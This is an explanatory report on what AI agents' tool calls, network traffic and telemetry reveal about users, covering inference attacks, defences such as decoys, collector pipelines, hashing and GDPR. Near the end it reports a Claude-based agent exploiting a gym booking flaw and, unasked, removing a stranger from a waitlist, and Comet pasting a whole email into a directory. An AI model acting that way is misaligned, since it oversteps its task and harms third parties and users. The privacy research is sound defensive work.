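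The operator of a single server can infer much of what a gateway operator could. When Duan and colleagues compared the same tasks from both positions, one server's calls raised the score 6.29 percentage points above guessing, and all the calls in the task raised it by another 3.09. The most revealing servers included those for flight search, web search, time, geocoding (turning an address into coordinates), and weather, since a weather query names a place.

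The attacker was right about citizenship in 57.73% of cases, religion in 50.03%, ethnicity in 49.85% and current location in 38.40%. It correctly inferred the most from shopping tasks (31.86% of all attributes) and the least from career learning (21.57%), with health tasks third at 23.25%. Duan and colleagues suggest that locations, products and budgets explain the differences, so the operator of a server that handles no medical data may still learn a lot about its users.

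Guessing is also cheap. All 4,000 runs with the default attacker, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, cost about $46, or a little over one cent each. The other three models tested scored between 25.29% and 28.32%, so the result does not depend on one attacker.

### Why the arguments reveal the most

The researchers also hid parts of each call from the attacker. When it could see only the server, the tool's name and description, and the order of calls, it got 14.53% of the attributes right. That rose to 27.71% when it could also see the arguments, and to 24.54% when it could see the results instead of the arguments.

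Most of the information about the user is in the tool-call arguments, because the agent writes them to fit the user's situation. For example, "physiotherapist", a postcode and "after 18:00" all come from the user's request. Results repeat some of these details but also list clinics the user will never visit. That may be why the record with both arguments and results scored 1.46 points lower than the record with arguments alone.

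It is harder to explain why the attacker did worse with only tool names and call order than with no record at all. Duan and colleagues conclude only that the useful information lies in the content of the calls. One possible reason is that every invented user in the benchmark did one task in each of the same four areas, so an attacker can infer little about a user from a flight search. The attacker may have read too much into such weak clues and replaced a common answer with a rarer, wrong one.

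If so, the benchmark doesn't account for real tool providers knowing which people use their servers. An agent that calls a fertility clinic's server discloses a good deal about its user before it sends any arguments.

The attacker almost never recovered names and contact details. Of 16,000 guesses at identifiers, 35 were correct: 34 names, one phone number, and no email addresses or government IDs. This was mainly because Duan and colleagues told the model that wrote the tasks to leave identifiers out. The agent saw only the conversation, so it rarely had a name to pass on. In a real booking, the agent sends the name and phone number as arguments, which the server can read. The result covers only what a model can infer from someone's searches, so it doesn't apply to servers that ask for these details.

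Without the identifiers, the attacker's score for the other 13 attributes was about 34%, compared with at most 24% for blind guessing.

### Reconstructing the request itself

A server's operator may be more interested in what the user wants today than in their religion or income. *IntentMiner* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests how well a tool server can reconstruct the user's request. Its program uses a model to examine each tool call in three steps, considering what the tool is for, what the arguments add, and whether the result confirms or corrects the guess. It then combines the calls into one statement of what the user wanted.

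Three other models judged whether that statement matched the original request. On average they agreed in 73 to 86% of cases, depending on which model did the reconstruction. When Yao and colleagues removed the arguments, the share of names and places that the program recovered fell by 18 to 20%. In one example, a user had asked which languages people commonly speak in Brazil, and without the arguments the program could determine only that the question was about some country.

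In one example, a user asked for a diet plan, and the agent called a food-recommendation tool with the arguments high blood pressure, borderline high cholesterol and prediabetes. The tool provider doesn't have to infer these conditions, because the tool needs them to recommend suitable foods.

These scores are much higher than those in PrivacyTrace because the task is easier. Agents make tool calls to carry out the user's request, and the calls reflect the user's education or birthplace only incidentally. The setup also sent all the calls for a request to one server, whereas in practice they may go to several companies. Few of the test dialogues were sensitive, with only 204 of the dataset's 11,300 containing the word "health".

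### Inferring a question from the sites an agent visits

*Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2025) examines what an internet provider can learn from agents that run on the user's own machine and research a question by visiting many websites, typically 70 to 140 domains per question. People may choose such an agent for privacy, since the prompt need not go to a vendor, but their internet provider can still see every domain the agent contacts.

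The attack works as follows:

1. The observer runs the same kind of agent on questions of its own and records which domains each question leads to.
2. It removes well-known advertising and analytics domains, along with very small packets, from the list.
3. It shows a language model five of these lists, each with the question behind it.
4. It gives the model a new list, from the target's connection, and asks for the question.

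Suppose the list contains a depression charity, a hospital, several medical encyclopedias and a directory of therapists. The model might infer that the user wants to recognise the signs of depression and find professional help. The observer doesn't recover the user's exact words, but has little need for them.

GPT-4 scored each reconstructed question from 0 to 1 on four criteria. In the main test, which used the agent GPT Researcher and 20 questions, the averages were 0.770 for the kind of task, 0.735 for the kind of source, 0.520 for the subject, and 0.640 for the level of detail. The observer learned the type of question more reliably than its exact subject. Another set of questions gave lower scores, from 0.430 to 0.615.

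These scores are not the share of questions the observer recovered, and in practice the scale does not seem to start at zero. An observer who saw only 2% of the domains, perhaps one or two sites, still scored 0.345 for inferring the kind of task.

The main test was also easier than an internet provider's job would be. GPT Researcher's lists came from the program's own log, which leaves out the ads and trackers that load with each page and everything else the household does online. AutoGen's lists included the ads and trackers, and its score for the kind of task was 0.565, although AutoGen also browses differently. Adding visit timing to the domain lists did not consistently improve the scores. Full web addresses, which an internet provider normally cannot see, raised all four scores.

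### Inferring traits over a week

For the second attack, Jeong and colleagues invented people with 32 traits each. They picked five traits per person and had a model write 21 to 35 questions that reflected them, spread over seven sessions. Using only the domains, the attacker inferred 12 to 14 traits with a similarity score above 0.7 for most people, and 19 at best. With three sessions, the number was more often 6 to 10.

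Longer observation clearly helps the attacker, as in PrivacyTrace, but the totals are probably inflated. Health insurance (0.98) and veteran status (0.90) were among the traits the attacker inferred best. Most people are not veterans, so an observer who always answers "not a veteran" will usually be right. PrivacyTrace reports how well blind guessing does, so readers can subtract that share from its results, but they can't do this with the trait scores.

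### The defences that Jeong and colleagues tested

One defence is to hide the real question among decoys. A model writes questions on related subjects, and the agent researches them alongside the real one. If the real question is about helping a friend with depression, a decoy might compare yoga and meditation as ways to sleep better. Another defence is to visit fewer sites.

| Condition | Kind of task | Kind of source | Subject | Level of detail |
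|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.770 | 0.735 | 0.520 | 0.640 |
| One decoy question | 0.610 | 0.615 | 0.420 | 0.545 |
| Five decoys | 0.565 | 0.590 | 0.395 | 0.500 |
| Five decoys, all domains in random order | 0.650 | 0.695 | 0.465 | 0.570 |
| 40% of the domains | 0.765 | 0.700 | 0.515 | 0.650 |
| 10% of the domains | 0.610 | 0.555 | 0.395 | 0.485 |

The first decoy helped most, and four more added little, even though each decoy requires another full run by the agent. Surprisingly, putting all the domains in random order weakened the defence. The test used only 20 questions, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

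Visiting fewer sites looks like the better tradeoff. A model rated the usefulness of the agent's reports at 8.55 with all the domains and 8.54 with a tenth of them. But the reduction has to be drastic, because an observer who saw 40% of the domains did almost as well as one who saw them all.

Decoys did less to protect traits. When the decoy questions came from an invented person with conflicting traits, the median score fell from 0.90 to 0.68 for work-related traits and from 0.44 to 0.41 for demographic traits. It did not change for behavioural traits.

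Jeong and colleagues consider a VPN or an anonymity network the only robust protection. Their attack assumes the user has neither and that domain lookups are unencrypted. A VPN sends all traffic through another company's server, so the internet provider no longer sees the domains, but the VPN company does.

### How the attack did on newer agents

Liang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, repeated the domain attack on four agents, including Codex, running models from 2026. On 500 separate questions from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, the attack identified each question's broad group with an F1 score of 0.73. On 378 turns from longer conversations, the score dropped to 0.08. A follow-up question may send the agent to fewer sites, and its meaning depends on what the user said before.

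Liang and colleagues ran this test to show that their own attack is stronger, so they had little reason to tune the older one. In their attack, a website rather than a network operator offers the agent a series of links and infers the user's question from its choices, a behavioural side channel like the one *AgentTell* measured. Still, their rerun of the older attack is a reason not to apply the 2025 scores to ordinary conversations with an agent.

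### Inferring from traffic to an agent in the cloud

If the agent runs on the vendor's servers, the user's network operator sees only a connection to the vendor. The operator therefore lacks the data that Jeong and colleagues' attack needs, but can still see the timing and size of the packets.

Earlier attacks used packet sizes to reconstruct the text of answers. A chatbot usually sends its answer piece by piece, as the model produces it. If each piece travels in its own packet, the packet sizes reveal word lengths, and a trained model can guess the sentence from the sequence of lengths. *SkillWatermark* (2026) reports that several providers have since added padding and now send pieces in groups, which makes the original attack ineffective.

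The shape of the traffic is harder to hide. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) found that the sizes and timing of the pieces still reveal the category of a prompt. An agent's tools add to the pattern. When ChatGPT draws a picture, for example, some text arrives, followed by a pause and a large download.

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, trained a program called AgentPrint on network traffic patterns. It divides a recording of traffic into 1,800 time slices and counts the packets and bytes sent in each direction. Despite padding, it identified which of 50 popular GPTs (custom versions of ChatGPT for particular purposes) a person was using with an F1 score of 0.866. The test assumed that the person was doing nothing else online at the time.

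The GPTs a person chooses can suggest their job. For simulated users in occupations where language models are most useful, a program's top three guesses included the true occupational category 73.9% of the time. For 49 real people, the rate was 69.1%, based on the GPTs they told researchers they would prefer to use rather than on recorded traffic.

The 73.9% is less impressive than it sounds, because an observer who always named the three largest categories (managers, clerical and service workers, and medical workers) would have been right for about 52% of the simulated users. In Liang and colleagues' rerun, AgentPrint identified the correct category of question 43% of the time for separate questions and 16% of the time in conversations.

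### What "metadata" means in these studies

Duan and colleagues found that metadata alone was worse than useless, while Jeong and colleagues reconstructed questions from metadata. The findings are compatible because the two studies use "metadata" to mean different things.

| Study | What it calls metadata | What it does not include |
|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues | Server, tool name and description | Arguments and results |
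| Yao and colleagues | Tool descriptions, arguments and results | The user's original request |
| Jeong and colleagues | Domains, timing and packet sizes | Full addresses, pages and prompts |
| Zhang and colleagues | Timing, direction and packet sizes | The text of the messages |

Under the usual distinction between content and metadata, arguments and results are content, so Yao and colleagues' result is really about content.

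The records also differ in how much they depend on the user's question. In PrivacyTrace, tool names came from a fixed catalogue on 25 servers, and `search_places` looks the same whether the user wants a physiotherapist or a restaurant. A choice among 25 servers can carry at most log₂ 25, or about 4.6 bits of information, while a choice among a million domains can carry up to about 20 bits. A research agent makes dozens of these domain choices to suit the question. A list of domains is therefore more like a tool call's arguments than its name in how much it can reveal about the question.

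Readers can judge a claim that a company "only keeps metadata" by asking whether the record would look different if the user had asked about something else. A log of domains, or of tool servers that each serve one medical condition, would look different, while a log with a thousand calls to `search_places` would hardly change.

### The physiotherapist task, observer by observer

In this task the browser runs on the user's laptop, the model runs on the vendor's servers, and the agent visits only two clinics' websites.

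| Observer | What it could infer | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Map server | Someone needs a physiotherapist near this postcode | The name, the complaint and the clinic the user chose |
| Calendar server | The user is looking for a free evening this week | The reason, unless the agent adds the appointment to the calendar |
| Gateway for both servers | The user wants physiotherapy in the evening, and perhaps works during the day | The clinics' pages and the booking form |
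| Gateway that also carries the browser's actions | Everything the agent typed, including the name, phone number and "lower back pain" | Little |
| Home internet provider | Which clinics the household looked at, and perhaps which one it booked | The complaint and the time of the appointment |
| Home internet provider, with the browser in the cloud | Someone used an agent, and it probably browsed the web | The clinics |

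The agent sends the search term and the postcode to the map server as arguments, so the server doesn't have to infer them. If the server also receives a persistent identifier, it can add this search to earlier ones and build the kind of linked record that scored highest in PrivacyTrace.

The fourth row shows why PrivacyTrace's low figure for names may be falsely reassuring. When an agent operates a browser through tools, the text it types into a form is the argument of a tool call. A company that sends those calls through its gateway therefore unintentionally collects its employees' phone numbers and medical complaints.

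The internet provider sees only a few domains, far fewer than in Jeong and colleagues' tests. But one with "physio" in its name is enough to suggest a health problem, and the provider already has the customer's name and address from the contract. It cannot easily tell which member of the household has the bad back. If the user turns on a VPN, the VPN company can make these inferences instead. *PersonaFingerprint* (2026) adds that VPN companies and office gateways can also see packet timing and sizes, which can reveal how a person browses as well as which sites they visit.

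### How far these estimates apply to real users

None of these studies tested its attack on real logs from a tool server, gateway or internet provider, so the reported figures could be too high or too low.

PrivacyTrace probably makes inference too easy in some ways. The model that wrote the tasks could see each user's full profile, so it may have included clues that a real person would not give. For example, a Muslim user's travel task might mention prayer times more often than a real traveller would. The dataset also makes inference too hard in other ways, because a real server may have years of calls from one customer rather than four tasks, and may also have an account name, a payment record or a network address.

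Forcing the attacker to guess every attribute also affects how to interpret the scores. A company that builds profiles would rather know three things reliably than have 17 guesses of which four or five are correct. Duan and colleagues therefore let the attacker answer only where it thought the calls supported an answer. It chose about three attributes per task and got about 46% of them right, or 1.3 correct attributes per task on average. Wrong guesses can also harm people, for example if an insurer acts on a health condition that the customer does not have.

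Users can make a rough estimate for themselves if their agent stores its transcripts locally, as Claude Code does:

1. Collect a few weeks of tool calls and sort them by server.
2. Write down the true answers for the 13 attributes that are not identifiers. Search the calls directly for names, phone numbers and email addresses.
3. Ask a model to guess the attributes with no calls, then with one server's calls, then with all of them. Use a model that runs on the same computer, because a remote one would send the whole record to another company.
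4. Ask the model to name the call that supports each guess.

For one person, luck alone can change the number of correct guesses by one or two, about as large as the effect PrivacyTrace found. The calls the model names are therefore more useful than the score. If the model guesses the user's town correctly and points to a weather query, the user knows which server received that information and in which argument.

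## Setting up an organisation's own logs of agent use

An employer that pays for its staff's agents usually wants to know what they cost, why they fail and whether anyone is misusing them. Claude Code and GitHub Copilot can both send records of each session to a server the employer chooses, separately from the usage reporting that goes to the vendor. The administrator who sets up this export decides how much of colleagues' work it contains. The employer can answer most of its questions without reading anyone's prompts.

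### OpenTelemetry and its conventions for agents

Both products use OpenTelemetry, an open-source framework that gives programs a common way to report what they are doing. According to GitHub's *OpenTelemetry for agent monitoring*, Copilot sends three kinds of data:

- Metrics are numbers that show patterns over time, such as how many tokens people used. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model processes, and vendors often charge by the token.
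- Events record single actions, such as a user rejecting an agent's edit.
- Traces connect the steps of one session. Each step is a "span" with a start, an end and a parent. A span for the whole task might contain one for a model call, one for reading a file, and another for a second model call.

An OpenTelemetry trace is thus a version of the session trace, but it need not contain any of the session's text.

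OpenTelemetry also maintains conventions for field names, so that one storage system can handle data from different products. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* requires each span to include the operation name and recommends recording token counts. Prompts, responses, tool arguments and tool results are opt-in, so software should leave them out by default. An organisation that needs this content can attach it to the spans, or store it elsewhere and put only a reference on the span. Storing it elsewhere lets the support team see the timings while a smaller group has access to the text.

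The conventions are still in development, and products follow them to different degrees. For example, the conventions count text that the model reads from its cache as input tokens, while Claude Code reports cached tokens separately. An administrator who doesn't add the cached tokens to Claude Code's input figure before comparing it with Copilot's will greatly underestimate how many tokens Claude Code uses.

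### What Claude Code and Copilot export by default

Neither product exports telemetry until somebody turns the export on. The table shows what each product then sends, according to Anthropic's *Monitoring* page for Claude Code and Microsoft's *Monitor agent usage with OpenTelemetry*.

| Data | Claude Code | Copilot in VS Code |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and responses | Left out; length only | Left out |
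| Tool arguments, including commands and file paths | Left out | Left out |
| Tool results | Left out; size only | Left out |
| User's identity | Email address and account numbers, if signed in with a Claude account | Name and computer left out |
| Repository | Left out | Address, branch and latest commit |
| Names of tool servers | Replaced by "custom" if the user configured the server | Hashed |
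| Tokens, models, durations | Included | Included |

The defaults are sensible but have gaps. Events from Claude's desktop app include the folders the user selected, and a folder may be named after a client or an unannounced product. Copilot can run scripts, called hooks, before or after an agent's actions. Microsoft lists the hooks' inputs and outputs among the exported fields without saying that they are exported only when content capture is on.

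Settings can also export more data than their names suggest. If an administrator turns on prompt logging in Claude Code, the program exports the model's responses too, unless a second variable turns that off. Another variable, `OTEL_LOG_RAW_API_BODIES`, exports the entire conversation history.

Copilot has apparently not always followed its documented default. Microsoft's *Copilot OpenTelemetry Metrics*, a setup guide that refers to a build from late July 2026, reports that six fields arrived in plain text with content capture switched off, including the user's request, the model's output, and the tools' arguments and results. The guide advises treating any store of Copilot telemetry as if it held prompts. A later version may have fixed this, but administrators can't tell from the documentation and should test for it.

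Administrators can set the export centrally. GitHub's *Enterprise-managed OpenTelemetry export for VS Code and CLI* (2026) announced that administrators can choose where Copilot's data goes, whether it includes content, and whether developers may change these settings. Microsoft warns that environment variables can still override the managed values in the older Copilot Chat extension, so it is worth removing them from managed machines. In Claude Code, a project's own settings files can't turn the export on, redirect it or add content to it. This protects developers, who often open repositories that strangers wrote. Anthropic's office agent, Cowork, needs a separate setup, which its *Monitoring* page explains.

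### A collector pipeline

A collector is a program that receives telemetry, changes it and passes it on. It lets the organisation remove data before storing it, which would not be possible if administrators sent the telemetry straight to a storage system.

The blog post Tech Adventures in Business Central's *"Dev X used 200k tokens with Opus" is not telemetry* (2026) describes a working collector for Claude Code and Copilot. Its author wanted to know which shared plugins a team used and what each repository cost. A pipeline along the same lines has six steps:

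1. **Receive.** Each developer's machine sends its records to the collector over an encrypted connection, with an access token. Every machine holds the same token, so it keeps outsiders out but does not stop a colleague from sending false records.
2. **Filter.** The collector keeps only the events on a list and discards the rest. The blogger's shortened example keeps three: a plugin loaded, a skill activated, and a subagent finished.
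3. **Hash identifiers.** The collector replaces the email address with a pseudonym, which is the first 16 characters of SHA-256(salt:email). The salt is a secret string that exists only on the collector.
4. **Drop content.** The collector deletes prompts, commands and tool arguments from the events it keeps.
5. **Export.** It sends what remains to the storage system, in this case Microsoft's Application Insights.
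6. **Delete.** The storage system erases records after a fixed period.

A list of what to keep is safer than a list of what to remove, because a software update can add new fields. Claude Code, for example, now puts the text of a prompt in two fields of the same event, `prompt` and `prompt_text`, because some storage systems lose the first one. If an organisation had prompt logging on and its collector deleted only `prompt`, the collector would have started storing prompts after the update. Ideally, the list of what to keep covers the fields within each event as well as the events.

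The fourth step is necessary even for an organisation that does not want to collect content. Claude Code hides the names of most third-party plugins unless the administrator sets `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS`, but setting that variable also exports commands and the queries that agents send to tool servers. The blogger needed the names, so the collector receives the commands and deletes them before storage. Anyone who can read the collector's memory or debugging output can still see them, so the organisation should run the collector itself.

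For the third step, the configuration printed in the post deletes the email address but no other identifier. Claude Code also attaches `user.account_id`, which has the same format as the account numbers in Anthropic's administration tools. An administrator who copied the printed lines unchanged could look up the person behind every pseudonym. To prevent this, the rules also need to delete or hash the account numbers and the installation's own `user.id`.

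To test the pipeline, the administrator puts a different canary in a prompt, a shell command, a file name and a query to a tool server, then searches the storage system for all four. The blogger did this for a command and a query and found neither canary. The administrator should first confirm that ordinary records from the same session have arrived, because the canaries would also be missing if no records had been stored.

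Deleting the stored records does not remove the transcripts on developers' machines. Claude Code's `cleanupPeriodDays` setting controls how long those transcripts stay, and the program can report when it has cleared them. Since VS Code 1.143, administrators at organisations that don't need a central store can instead have Copilot write telemetry to a file on the developer's machine.

### Why a hashed name still identifies someone

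An unsalted hash of a staff member's email address is as easy to match as the hashed addresses that shops send to OpenAI. Someone with a list of eight staff needs only eight calculations. Copilot's hashed tool-server names have the same weakness, because they are plain SHA-256 hashes of names that an administrator can guess. Anthropic makes Claude Code's hash of the organisation's settings opt-in because someone could recover a short policy by hashing guesses.

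A secret salt stops this attack by anyone who doesn't have the salt, but the employer has it and can recalculate every pseudonym at any time.

Someone without the salt can often still work out who is who, because each person's pseudonym stays the same across sessions. Picking one person out of eight takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information, which three yes-or-no facts can provide if each halves the remaining candidates. A manager may well know who starts before nine, who works on the refunds code, and who was on holiday in the second week of August. A single certain match can also identify someone. If the manager saw Maria start a session at 14:05 and the store holds only one session from that minute, the manager can use its pseudonym to find all her other sessions.

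Under the GDPR, pseudonymised data therefore remains personal data in the employer's hands. The hash is still useful, since it prevents casual browsing by name and limits the damage if the store leaks without the salt. An administrator can also change the salt every month and destroy the old one, which still allows a count of each month's users but breaks the link to earlier months. Reports should also leave out small groups, because a chart showing that none of the eight people in a team used the agent reveals something about each of them, even without names.

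### One session, field by field

Suppose a developer in an eight-person payments team asks Claude Code to repair a failing test. The agent reads two files, runs the test, looks up a ticket on an internal tool server, edits a file and commits the change. The organisation has turned on tool details so that it can see the names of tool servers. This is what each purpose needs:

| Field | Billing | Debugging | Security review | Adoption counts |
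|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Month | Exact | Exact | Month |
| Email and account numbers | No | No | Pseudonym | Monthly pseudonym, until counted |
| Team | Yes | No | No | Department only |
| Session number | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Version of the program | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Model | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Tokens and estimated cost | Yes | No | No | No |
| Tool's name | No | Yes | Yes | No |
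| Tool server's name | No | Yes | Yes | If the question is which servers people use |
| Success, duration, type of error | No | Yes | No | No |
| Permission decision and its source | No | No | Yes | No |
| Commands and file paths | No | No | Only a flag | No |
| Repository | Only if projects pay | No | Yes | No |
| Prompt, response and tool results | No | No | No | No |
| Lines changed, commits, active time | No | No | No | No |

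After filtering, the session would leave records like these:

| Purpose | What remains of the session |
|---|---|
| Billing | November, payments team, model, token counts, estimated cost |
| Debugging | 10:14:07, session 5c1e, version 2.1.310, `Bash`, failed after 4.2 seconds, `ShellError` |
| Security review | 10:15:31, person 9f2c, session 81d0, `tickets` server, allowed by a standing permission, no flag |
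| Adoption counts | One of 31 people in engineering who used the agent in November |

The session has a different number in the debugging and security records. If the numbers matched, anyone with access to both sets of records could join them and attach a person to every error.

The debugging record shows that a command failed but not which one. The developer still has the full transcript on their own machine and can show support staff the relevant lines. That takes longer than searching a central store, but the developer decides who reads their prompts.

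For security review, the collector can check each command against a list of patterns, such as uploads to unknown addresses, store only whether it matched, and then delete the command. This check misses anything the patterns don't cover, so an organisation with high-value systems may reasonably decide to keep full commands for a short time in a store that only two or three investigators can open. Claude Code doesn't look for anomalies itself, and Anthropic leaves that to the organisation's security software.

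The cost figure in the billing record is good enough for dividing costs between teams, but Anthropic calls it an approximation and directs customers to its billing data for the official amount.

### Using the logs to judge staff

By default, Claude Code attaches the signed-in user's email address to counts of sessions, lines of code, commits, pull requests and active time. Copilot can measure how much of the agent's code remains after a developer accepts it. Some suppliers of storage systems advertise this kind of detail. Coralogix offers a dashboard with per-user activity for Copilot's command-line agent, and Last9's *Claude Code* page explains how to break down costs by model and email address. An employer could therefore rank its staff by agent use within an afternoon of switching on the export, though these documents don't show how many employers do so.

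Employers have understandable reasons to look at individuals' use of agents. Unused licences waste money, and one runaway session can cost more than a team's normal week. Anthropic suggests alerts for unusually high session volume from specific users, which could also catch a stolen account. Managers will also want to know whether agents make people more productive, and Anthropic offers a guide to measuring the return on investment.

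Usage numbers are poor evidence of how well someone works. Claude Code counts a session when a user opens its dashboard of agents, and it logs a prompt event for turns it starts on its own. Its count of active time leaves out idle time, which presumably includes time a developer spends thinking or reading code in another window. Work that people request through a shared identity, as in Claude's Slack channels, may not appear under their names.

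Token counts depend heavily on how often a developer starts a new session. Many agents resend the whole session at every turn, so if each turn adds k tokens, n turns send about k × n(n + 1) / 2 input tokens in total. One session of 40 turns sends 820 × k tokens, while four sessions of 10 turns send 220 × k. Two developers could therefore do the same work in the same number of turns, yet one would appear to use the agent nearly four times as much. The gap could be much smaller if the dashboard excludes cached tokens. Staff who know they are ranked by token count can move up the ranking by never starting a new session.

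The blogger discards lines of code, commits and pull requests at the collector so that nobody mistakes the dashboard for a productivity score. This seems right, because a manager can't misuse data that the organisation doesn't store.

Workers may object even to accurate figures. People ask an agent questions they would be embarrassed to ask a colleague, and a log with content records them. The blogger writes, "I'd rather someone read my browser history than my prompt history." Workers who expect their employer to read their prompts may stop asking or move to a personal account, and the security team then can't see the activity it set up the logs to monitor.

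Besides its use in supervision, a full session trace would be good material for training an agent to do more of the job, as would the project snapshots that ZCode collected. The trace also shows what the person asked for and how they tested the result. An employer that began logging to find faults and later used the same traces for training would have staff helping to automate their own work without having told them at the start.

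The law on workplace monitoring varies by country, but advance notice is a common theme:

- In the EU, the GDPR requires a stated purpose and a legal basis. Consent is seldom a sound basis at work, because an employee can rarely refuse freely. Data collected for debugging doesn't automatically become available for appraisals or training.
- The European Court of Human Rights ruled in *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017) in favour of an engineer who lost his job after his employer monitored his messages. The judges asked whether the employer had warned him beforehand, and whether a less intrusive method would have worked.
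- German works councils have a say before an employer introduces technical systems that can monitor staff's behaviour or performance, which would normally include a dashboard of agent use by person.
- The EU's AI Act classes AI systems that evaluate workers' performance as high-risk. A chart of token counts is probably not such a system, but a model that reads session traces and scores the people in them may well be.
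- New York State requires private employers to give new staff written notice of electronic monitoring. US law is otherwise fairly permissive about monitoring on an employer's own systems.

An administrator should therefore write down the purpose of each record before turning on the export, tell staff what the logs contain, and involve any staff representatives. The field table above can supply most of the notice to staff.

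### Observability suppliers as additional recipients

Many organisations send their telemetry to an observability service, a company that stores and displays records from running software. The service then also receives the session, and it has its own staff, retention periods and subcontractors. A developer whose prompts previously went to the employer and the model's provider may now be disclosing them to a company they have never heard of.

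How much the service receives depends on the settings. Langfuse, which specialises in language-model applications, receives token counts, conversation numbers, and the repository's address, branch and commit from Copilot even when content capture is off. With content capture on, LangChain's service LangSmith receives full prompts, responses, tool arguments and results, so a password in a file that the agent reads would end up there. LangChain recommends turning on content capture only in trusted environments where it is acceptable to capture source code and file contents.

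Some services make it easy to skip the collector. AWS notes, for example, that Copilot can send its metrics directly to Amazon CloudWatch without one. Metrics contain much less information than traces, so the risk is modest, but the organisation then has no step of its own for removing fields before the data reaches the service. Placing a collector in front of any outside service is safer, even if at first it only deletes identifiers.

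Turning on traces in Claude Code can also disclose a little more to tool servers. When tracing is active and the program connects directly to Anthropic, it adds a `traceparent` header to its requests to the model and to remote MCP servers. The header contains a number shared by all requests that follow from one prompt, so two tool servers that compared their logs could tell that a search at one and a booking at the other belonged to the same task. An organisation that needs only costs and error rates can avoid this by exporting metrics and events and leaving tracing off.

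## Deciding which traces an agent should leave

Testing can show what an agent discloses, but not whether it should disclose it. Users generally want agents to leave fewer records, while publishers, shops, vendors and accident investigators want more, sometimes for good reasons.

### The argument for minimal traces

The argument has four steps:

1. An agent acts for its user and owes that user loyalty.
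2. The agent's traces reveal more than the task requires.
3. The user can neither see the disclosure nor undo it.
4. The agent should therefore disclose no more than the task needs.

Measurements support the claim that traces reveal too much, but some support it more strongly than others. Comet pasted a whole forwarded email into a therapist directory, while a model that saw the calls to one tool server guessed only about one more attribute per person than it did without them. The claim that users cannot undo a disclosure holds best for advertising, because no browser setting can retrieve a bid request from the companies that received it.

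The idea of loyalty comes from work on browsers. *Privacy Principles* (2025) is a statement from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops the web's technical standards. It describes a browser as a "user agent", software that stands between a person and the web, and gives it four duties. Protection means limiting what others collect and how long they keep it. Discretion means taking care over how it discloses the data it manages, which is different from keeping everything secret. Honesty means telling users what they need to know at a time when they can use it. Loyalty means putting the user first, even ahead of the company that made the software. W3C uses the term "self-dealing" for cases where that company uses the data for its own benefit and against the user's interest.

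W3C's *Web User Agents* (2026) counts AI systems that perform actions for a person as user agents too. One of its examples limits the duty of protection to what a browser can feasibly avoid. A browser fails in this duty if it sends the same identifying cookie to frames embedded in unrelated sites, but not if it reveals a stable network address, which browsers cannot currently avoid. By this standard, Nova Act and Browser Use fell short because they partitioned storage less than Chrome did. The 2026 text is a draft that W3C has not endorsed, whereas W3C's members endorsed the 2025 principles.

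### Who owes the loyalty

A program cannot owe anyone a duty, so the duty has to fall on a person or company. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) assigns it to developers, who should not put engagement or revenue ahead of users' welfare when making design choices. A fiduciary is someone, such as a trustee, whom the law requires to put another person's interests first. Holding developers to that standard is still mostly a proposal. According to *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026), fiduciary duty does not currently extend to conversational AI.

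An agent's loyalty to its user also has limits. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) concludes that developers should train agents to be loyal to their users except where an action would break the law. An agent can also have more than one principal, as when an employee uses an agent that the employer pays for and configures. A loyal agent can still harm a stranger. In *AI agent hacks gym booking system*, Sharma (2026) describes an Australian who asked an agent running on Claude to book a gym class. The agent found a flaw that let it book months ahead of the normal limit and, without being asked, removed another person from a waitlist.

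The argument can still hold despite these points if we narrow its first step to the claim that a vendor should not design its agent to disclose the user's data for somebody else's benefit. This justifies leaving minimal traces for advertisers and trackers, but it is no reason to withhold evidence from the person who lost a place on the waitlist.

### What the GDPR requires

The GDPR makes part of the argument binding in the EU. Under Article 5, a company must collect personal data for specified purposes, limit the data to what is necessary for those purposes, and keep them in identifiable form no longer than necessary. It must also be able to show that it has done so. Article 25 applies these limits to product design. By default, a company may process only the data necessary for each purpose, which limits how much it collects, how extensively it processes the data, how long it stores them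 and who can access them.

Grok Build 0.2.93 would be hard to defend under Article 25. A repository's history normally contains the names and email addresses of the people who wrote the code, which are personal data. xAI would have to name a purpose that needed every file and every past version by default, and debugging hardly qualifies.

The GDPR requires less than the argument for minimal traces does, because it judges necessity by the purpose of the company processing the data rather than by the user's task. A company that tracks people to build advertising profiles can claim that it needs their browsing histories. It still needs a legal basis, which on European websites is usually consent, but an agent that clicks "accept" appears to supply one. The GDPR also exempts people who handle data for purely personal reasons, so it doesn't apply to someone who tells an agent about a friend's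 illness, although it does apply to the agent's vendor.

### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity offers a standard that does not depend on a company's chosen purpose. Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, ties privacy to the norms of particular settings, such as medicine, friendship or work. A flow of information is appropriate if it follows the norms of the setting it comes from. *PrivacyFlow* (2026), which applies the theory to agents, lists the five parameters that describe a flow. Two flows from the physiotherapist task show how they work:

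| Parameter | The booking form | A tracker on the clinic's page |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The agent, on the patient's instruction | The browser, without the patient's knowledge |
| Recipient | The clinic | An advertising company |
| Subject | The patient | The patient |
| Type of information | Name, phone number, "lower back pain" | The address of a physiotherapist's page |
| Transmission principle | In confidence, to obtain treatment | In return for advertising revenue |

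The clinic receives far more information than the tracker, but only the flow to the tracker breaks the norms. The number of facts disclosed is therefore a poor measure of harm, and "no more than the task needs" works better as a limit on what each recipient gets than as a limit on the total.

Nissenbaum (2011) argues in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* that better privacy notices cannot make consent meaningful, because nobody can understand all the relevant facts when they choose. The problem is worse when an agent answers a consent banner that the user never sees. In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, Nissenbaum (2019) adds that raw data such as GPS coordinates can escape privacy norms entirely because they appear to have no meaning. The postcodes and times in an agent's tool calls seem easy to overlook for the same reason.

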